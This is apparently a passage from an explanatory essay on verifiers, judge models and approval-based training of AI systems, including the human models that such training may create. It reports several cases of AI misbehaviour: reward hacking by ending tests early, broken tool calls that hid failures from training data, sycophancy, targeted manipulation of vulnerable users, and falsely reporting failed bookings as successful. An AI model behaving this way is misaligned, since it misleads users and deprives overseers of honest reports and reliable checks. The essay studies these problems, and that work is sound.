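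People can also choose how a theorem is proved. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave their AI agents an initial blueprint and followed the original proof, which spans thousands of journal pages.

Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it has no valid proof. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because a proof of it can pass the check. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but someone who saw only "checked in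 Lean" could easily assume so.

The length of a proof has little to do with how much human checking its statement needs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Levent Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, but that the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right.

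### Choosing among correct solutions

When *K* solutions pass, a person who picks one provides up to log₂ *K* bits of information that the verifier could not have provided. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about how slow any program for a certain logic problem must be. Anthropic released its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali then posted proofs, aiming for simplicity rather than the best bounds. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), published on Computational Complexity, recommends starting with O'Donnell's. Choosing O'Donnell's proof over the other three is some evidence that a reader values simplicity.

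Mathematicians also edit AI proofs. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a new algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, and the three human authors verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. The simplifying and clarifying go beyond checking correctness and reflect what the authors think readers need.

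People also discard correct work. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that was formalising a theorem about packing spheres when the company Math, Inc. produced a machine-checked proof with AI. The team found the code harder to clean up than to replace, so they discarded it and started again, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues want formal proofs that people can reuse and learn from, and they think Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem probably has little lasting value. Hales, by contrast, says he cares most that mathematics is consistent and reliable. Checking a proof in Lean would give the same result for Hales as for Avigad and colleagues, but they would probably choose different proofs to keep.

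### Judge models as indirect human filters

Developers can automate some of this taste with a *judge model*, which grades outputs in place of a person. If they trained the judge on human preferences, its verdict depends on the output and on the judge's weights φ, and the weights depend on what people chose:

people's preferences θ → their recorded choices → judge's weights φ → outputs kept

For a fixed judge, more verdicts add no information about θ, just as with a test suite. But the judge, which is part of the specification, contains whatever it learned about people in training, including from the text it first trained on. A model trained on the judge's verdicts can learn some of this without receiving any human choices, but it can't learn more about people from the verdicts than the judge learned in training. Like a reward model, the judge also passes on people's mistakes.

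### Passing tests and being wanted

In software, automatic checkers and people can differ widely in what they accept. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Models had produced the changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades solutions with automatic tests. An earlier METR comparison (2025) covered only 18 tasks, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

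The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency between reviewers. METR based this adjustment on 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of those, so METR divided the approval rates for AI-written changes by 0.68. The adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rates.

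The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so this doesn't measure the best the models could do. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

Taste explains only part of the gap. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but they rejected others for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the problem. The Decoder emphasises that many of the rejections were for functional errors. A better test suite could have caught those errors without information about the maintainers' preferences.

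FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to put more of the maintainers' judgement into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for what they would merge. Ordinary tests check what the code does, other automatic checks limit which files it changes, and a language model grades qualities such as readability against the maintainers' written instructions.

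One task asks for a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of long warnings and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output was the same as if every line had gone through LOG_WARNING, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. It failed the maintainers' criteria because if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING prints, only the first line of each long warning will go to the new place. The program's current output can't reveal this preference, which is about how easily the code can be changed later.

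Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Maintainers expect a contributor to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and write tests that catch real bugs, even if the request mentions none of this. They also expect someone who fixes a bug in one place to look for the same bug elsewhere. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement that would block a merge, and otherwise gets a weighted score:

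| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The tasks are harder in several ways, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of unstated preferences.

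The last two models make a more informative comparison because Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning, according to its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by about 6 points on both versions, so whatever the training improved seems to carry over to the stricter criteria.

FrontierCode's grading is automatic, but a model trained on it would still learn a lot about what maintainers like, because the maintainers spent 40 hours per task writing their preferences into the specification.

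### What verifier mistakes do to training

A verifier can accept bad outputs or reject good ones. Accepting bad ones does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and also 2% of the wrong ones. If half of a model's attempts are correct, 98% of the accepted attempts will be correct. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, only about 5% of the accepted attempts will be, so the model will train almost entirely on mistakes.

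Models can also learn to make mistakes that a checker accepts. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned during training to end a program before all the tests had run. Because of a flaw in the checker, this counted as a pass, so training made it more common. Composer exploited a similar gap when it made broken tool calls, which kept its failures out of Cursor's training data.

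Proof checkers are much harder to fool, though Lean had a bug this year that affected its reliability. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, on an inert copy of the proof so malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirms that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes its conclusion as a new axiom.

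Tests for code can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked, but people had already screened that benchmark for it. If a test requires the original author's function names or error messages, training on it teaches the model that author's habits, so the model can learn more about people from a badly written test than from a good one.

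To find both kinds of mistake, Lu and colleagues have each task's author try to pass with a deliberately lazy solution, then write a valid solution that differs from the expected one. They report a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. These checks take a lot of human work and are possible only where people can say fairly precisely what counts as success, so there is no test suite for whether a condolence letter is tactful.

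People can judge the letter, but they also make mistakes. When Cognition audited the code that maintainers had originally merged, it often found subtle faults, and in one case a security vulnerability. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution now differs from the code that was merged.

Using both filters in turn gives better code and a clearer signal about people. If a person chooses only among solutions that have passed good tests, fewer rejections will be due to bugs, and a larger share will reflect what the person prefers. Some safety researchers recommend keeping this information from narrow solvers. A developer who wants to do that could instead pick at random among the solutions that pass. With eight passing solutions, a random pick would withhold up to 3 bits per problem, but on METR's figures, a maintainer would reject it about half the time.

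## Whether training on approval makes a narrow solver model people

People reject a lot of code that passes its tests, so developers have a good reason to train a solver on what people accept. In *approval-based training*, the reward is a person's acceptance of the output. A solver trained this way might learn only about circuits or molecules, or it might also form a *human model* of the people who judge its work. A human model is anything inside a system that predicts what people will do, believe or approve.

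The argument that approval-based training produces human models has three steps:

1. Whether a person accepts a solution depends on the person as well as on the solution.
2. Training reinforces whatever gets solutions accepted.
3. If something in the solver's input helps to predict how this person will decide, a solver that uses it will get more solutions accepted, so training will favour using it.

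The developer doesn't have to want a human model for this to happen.

### Two reviewers with opposite tastes

Suppose a solver designs circuit layouts for two reviewers, Ana and Ben, who send equal numbers of requests. It can make each layout compact or spacious. Ana accepts 80% of compact layouts and 20% of spacious ones, while Ben accepts 20% of compact layouts and 80% of spacious ones.

If the solver has no information about who sent a request, it gets 50% of its layouts accepted whatever it does. If it can always tell the reviewers apart, it gets 80%. In between, if it guesses the reviewer correctly with probability *q* and produces that person's favourite kind of layout, the share accepted is

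0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*

| What the solver can use | Chance of identifying the reviewer | Layouts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| A weak clue in the wording | 60% | 56% |
| One earlier verdict from the same person | 80% | 68% |
| Three earlier verdicts from the same person | 90% | 74% |
| The reviewer's name | 100% | 80% |

Even a weak clue about the reviewer is worth using. If Ana always gives dimensions in millimetres and Ben in inches, the rule "compact for millimetres, spacious for inches" gets 80% of layouts accepted. This rule is a human model in the broad sense, because it predicts what each reviewer will approve, but it doesn't represent Ana or her reasons for liking compact layouts.

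A solver that can't tell who is asking can't tailor layouts to Ana or Ben, but it can still form a model of average approval. If Ana sends 70% of the requests, a solver that always produces compact layouts gets 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% accepted, so training will favour compact layouts for everyone. The solver can also learn tastes that the reviewers share. Suppose Ana and Ben are both half as likely to accept a layout without labels, even though labels make no difference to the circuit. With equal numbers of requests, they accept 50% of labelled layouts and 25% of unlabelled ones, so the solver learns to add labels.

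### What could block the argument

The first step fails if acceptance depends on quality alone. If Ana and Ben accepted exactly the layouts that work, their verdicts would match a verifier's and reveal nothing about either of them. Few real reviewers are that consistent, and they may also share a blind spot, in which case the solver learns that a certain fault doesn't reduce its reward. It then exploits a human weakness, although it has learned only which layouts earn reward.

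A shortage of data is a more common obstacle, but mostly to modeling unusual people. Suppose a thousand reviewers each give five verdicts, and each has either Ana's tastes or Ben's. The solver can learn the two patterns from all 5,000 verdicts, then use a reviewer's five verdicts to match them to the right pattern about 94% of the time. The tastes of a reviewer who resembles nobody else would be much harder to learn.

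Developers can also remove information about who is asking, though removing names may not be enough. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User awareness in frontier models*, point out that some coding agents put the user's email address in the model's context, and that models can identify some authors from their writing style alone. They found that leading models can behave differently when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher, for example by being less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. A solver that receives only a circuit specification in a fixed format gets far fewer clues about the user than a chatbot does, but the specification could still identify Ana if she designs only hearing aids.

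Small capacity does little to prevent a crude model of people, since the rule about millimetres and inches needs almost none, but it is more likely to prevent a detailed one. A small solver will probably use most of its capacity to make circuits that work, because a broken circuit loses more approval than an unfashionable one.

### Chemists choosing between molecules

Drug discovery is a good test of the first step, because chemists regularly choose which of many candidate molecules to develop. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 chemists to pick promising starting points from about 4,000 small molecules. They then built a separate statistical model of each chemist's choices.

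Most of the chemists' choices were fairly predictable and usually depended on only one or two properties, such as size or the arrangement of rings. The chemists often cared about the same properties but wanted different values. One favoured molecules with one or two separate rings, which another tended to reject, much like Ana and Ben. Many overestimated how many properties they used, and some didn't realise that size mattered to them. A model trained on someone's choices can therefore pick up a pattern that the person couldn't have described.

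In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) studied a model that can't tell who is choosing. They showed 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis pairs of molecules and asked which they preferred, leaving the question deliberately vague. This feedback was explicit, so the researchers didn't have to infer preferences from a lack of response. They trained a small neural network on more than 5,000 choices as if they all came from one person, using only descriptions of the molecules as inputs.

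The network learned a model of the chemists' average approval. Its score for predicting which molecule a chemist had preferred in a pair it hadn't seen rose from 0.60 after 1,000 choices to over 0.74 after 5,000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was still rising when the data ran out. The network's ratings correlated only weakly with the standard properties that chemistry software calculates, so it had learned something those properties don't capture.

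The chemists' consistency gives a rough idea of how much a model could gain from knowing who made each choice. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the chemists' agreement with each other was 0.40 and 0.32 in two preliminary rounds, and their agreement with their own earlier choices was about 0.6. The difference suggests that part of each chemist's taste is stable but personal, and a model that pools everyone's choices can't learn that part.

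Choung and colleagues also used the network to guide a program that generates new molecules, making it a narrow solver optimised for predicted approval. At moderate settings, the program produced plausible drug-like molecules. When they pushed it beyond the range of scores in their data, it produced odd and sometimes invalid ones, which they attribute to the program exploiting the network's mistakes. The chemists would presumably have rejected these molecules. A solver trained this way can fail without deceiving anyone, because it is optimised for a flawed estimate of what people like.

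These studies support the first step of the argument and show that a few thousand choices are enough to learn shared tastes. Neither tested whether a solver would infer on its own which chemist was asking.

### Flattery from user feedback

Chatbots get much more information about the person than a molecule generator does, and there is some evidence of how they use it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

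OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also doesn't show that the model had learned to recognise particular users, since flattery that pleases people on average would be enough to raise the reward.

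In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training can teach a model to single out a minority of users. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges. Only 2% rewarded the model for encouraging those urges, and the text describing each user contained hints about their character. The model learned to encourage the 2% while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

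Training can teach a model to recognise a rare user even when this barely raises the overall acceptance rate, because it adjusts the model's response to each kind of input. If Ben sent 2% of the requests and Ana the rest, always producing compact layouts would get 78.8% accepted, and recognising Ben would raise this only to 80%. But on Ben's own requests, acceptance would rise from 20% to 80%.

Williams and colleagues suggest that paid raters are harder to exploit than users because the model usually gets no information about who will rate an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This matches the example with the reviewer hidden and suggests that hiding the reviewer is useful, even though it can't prevent flattery. However, language models played all the users in this experiment, and a language model also wrote the hints about each user's character. The experiment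 is good evidence that such targeting can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens with real people.

### Predicting approval and modelling a mind

A system's behaviour alone can't show how detailed its model of people is. The system may just estimate how likely someone is to accept an output, or it may contain a description of a person that it can use for many purposes, such as working out what they believe, what they have overlooked and how they would react to a lie. A description like that would be much more useful for manipulating someone.

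The filter in the early version of Copilot probably belongs at the simple end, because a formula with eleven inputs is too simple to represent anyone's beliefs. Jackson and colleagues' best guess is that the filter used those inputs to predict whether the programmer would accept a suggestion. They presume that Cursor Tab has formed an internal estimate of acceptance, which could be almost as simple, since it requires only one number per suggestion. They don't report looking for this estimate inside the model.

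Researchers train simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read facts from a model's internal activity. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported probes that could read a user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status from a chatbot's internal activity with 94–98% accuracy. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports probes that reached 100% accuracy at identifying users' demographic groups from how the users introduced themselves.

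A high probe score doesn't prove that the model has inferred anything about the user, because the text itself may reveal the user's traits. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training a classifier on short sequences of text from Chen and colleagues' conversations, without looking inside the chatbot. The classifier scored 92–98%, about as well as the probes. Language models had written those conversations to reveal the user's traits, so Garg concludes that the probe scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

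Better evidence comes from changing the model's internal activity and seeing whether its answers change. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

1. They had a model read a real conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their likely income. The answers show what the model infers, which may be wrong about the actual person.
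2. They compressed the model's internal activity during the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. They added those numbers to the activity of a second copy, which saw only the questions.
4. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the model that had read the conversation.

The researchers then edited the inferred user in Llama-3.1-8B, which changed the model's answer about the chosen trait in 78% of tests, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. Changing the inferred income from middle to low also made the model's travel suggestions cheaper. So these models contain information about the user that affects what they write. The edits weren't precise, though, since answers about other traits changed 37% of the time.

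Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit statements about the user worked badly on ordinary conversations. Their scores fell from about 0.98 to about 0.4, where 1 is perfect. When they averaged the users that each model had inferred across the conversations, the average for all three models was a European man with a middle income and no political leaning. They think this average probably depends on which conversations they used.

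None of these results shows that approval-based training created the user model. Chatbots first train on huge amounts of human writing, which contains many clues about how age, income and style go together. Training on approval may mostly teach them to use what they learned from that writing. A solver trained only on circuits or molecules would have to build its model of people from accept-or-reject verdicts, each of which carries very little information.

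Researchers could test this by training two copies of a narrow solver, one on a verifier's verdicts and one on reviewers' acceptances. If a probe could identify the reviewer more accurately from the approval-trained copy than from the other copy or from the requests alone, training on approval would have added information about the reviewer. Editing that information and checking whether the design changed would show whether the solver used it. To find out whether the solver contained more than a predictor of approval, researchers would need to test whether it could predict the reviewer's other behaviour. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) proposes one such test for chatbots, in which the model writes the user's next message. For a circuit solver, the equivalent might be to predict which fault a reviewer would overlook. A solver could pass this test without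 having learned why the reviewer wanted the circuit, because reviewers with different purposes could choose the same designs.

### The case for systems without human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that safety researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people. It distinguishes people's *actual preferences*, meaning what they would want on reflection, from *procedures for evaluating* those preferences, such as approval or what looks good in the time available. According to the paper, a human model captures the evaluation procedure, so a system that fits that procedure too closely can win approval without giving people what they want.

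Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Engineers test it on invented cities first, and the designs look good. This is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good if the system has no human model. If it has one, the designs may look good partly because the system has fitted them to the engineers' judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant call the engineers' inspection a less *independent audit* in the second case, and compare the system to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject.

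The GPT-4o update is an example of a weak audit. OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then tested it on a small group of users with measures that included the same kind of ratings. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users liked it.

Removing approval from training doesn't make an audit fully independent. Engineers who reject a strange design will change the system and try again, so they may eventually keep a version that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure much weaker because it operates less often. Limits on information support their view, since choosing the best of eight versions conveys at most 3 bits about the engineers' judgement, while 10,000 accept-or-reject verdicts could convey up to 10,000 bits. Kumar and Garrabrant also accept that a task can reveal something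 about people even if nobody judges the results. A transport system, for example, has to suit its passengers.

Kumar and Garrabrant have other worries about human models. A programming mistake could do more harm in a system that represents what people want, for instance by reversing the sign of the goal. A system that can predict people's mistakes is also close to being able to exploit them. And a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally. They don't regard their arguments as decisive, and admit that useful tasks are hard to specify without a human model.

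A related proposal on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, would restrict human models instead of banning them. A *behaviorist genie* is an advanced AI that understands objects and technology in depth but can model minds only in ways its designers have approved. The name refers to the behaviourist psychologists, who avoided explaining people by their inner thoughts. The designers could presumably approve a simple predictor of acceptance like Copilot's filter.

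The restriction is hard to enforce. Arbital's requirements include a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, even when the AI is modelling something that humans have only partly affected. A reviewer's verdict is one such thing, so training on approval would keep giving the AI a reason to go beyond its approved models. In a comment on the proposal, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the idea could become relevant one day but seemed too unlikely to be worth attention while more urgent problems remained.

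### Whether useful systems can do without them

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Kumar and Garrabrant that the most useful systems will be those with the most information about what people want. Such systems will understand people well, so a ban on human models would make AI much less useful. Shah thinks avoiding human models would help only in unusual circumstances, such as if countries agreed not to build the most useful systems. He thinks researchers should expect systems to model people and should learn to deal with that.

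Human models are also hard to avoid if people supervise an AI system's reasoning, because a system that has to satisfy its supervisors benefits from learning what satisfies them. Williams and colleagues saw something similar with an automatic supervisor. Their model had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from its training data, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

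Garrabrant and Shah discussed the disagreement again in 2021 and found more common ground. Shah argued that the task matters more than where the feedback comes from, because a physics solver needs to know much less about people than a sales assistant does. Garrabrant pointed out that judging a system's reasoning, as well as its results, gives it much more information about the judges. Shah accepted this for subjects like physics, where the system would otherwise get little information about people, but thought it would make almost no difference in sales.

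By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. It is probably easier to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people than whether its thoughts about people are honest or manipulative, so a rule against thinking about people would be easier to check. But checking it depends on tools for reading a model's internal activity, and Garg's results show how easily such tools can mislead. A probe may also miss signs of the reviewer that are there.

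Shah still considered supervision more promising, but favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. Shah also expected the protection to weaken in very capable systems, because even a physics solver might learn about people quickly if that helped it get resources.

A developer training a circuit solver could follow Garrabrant's reasoning by using a verifier, or by having anonymous people judge only finished layouts. The solver could still learn average tastes from the human verdicts, though it would have little reason to learn more. But the developer could not reject a layout because the reasoning behind it was bad, which is the kind of supervision Shah hopes will keep capable systems safe.
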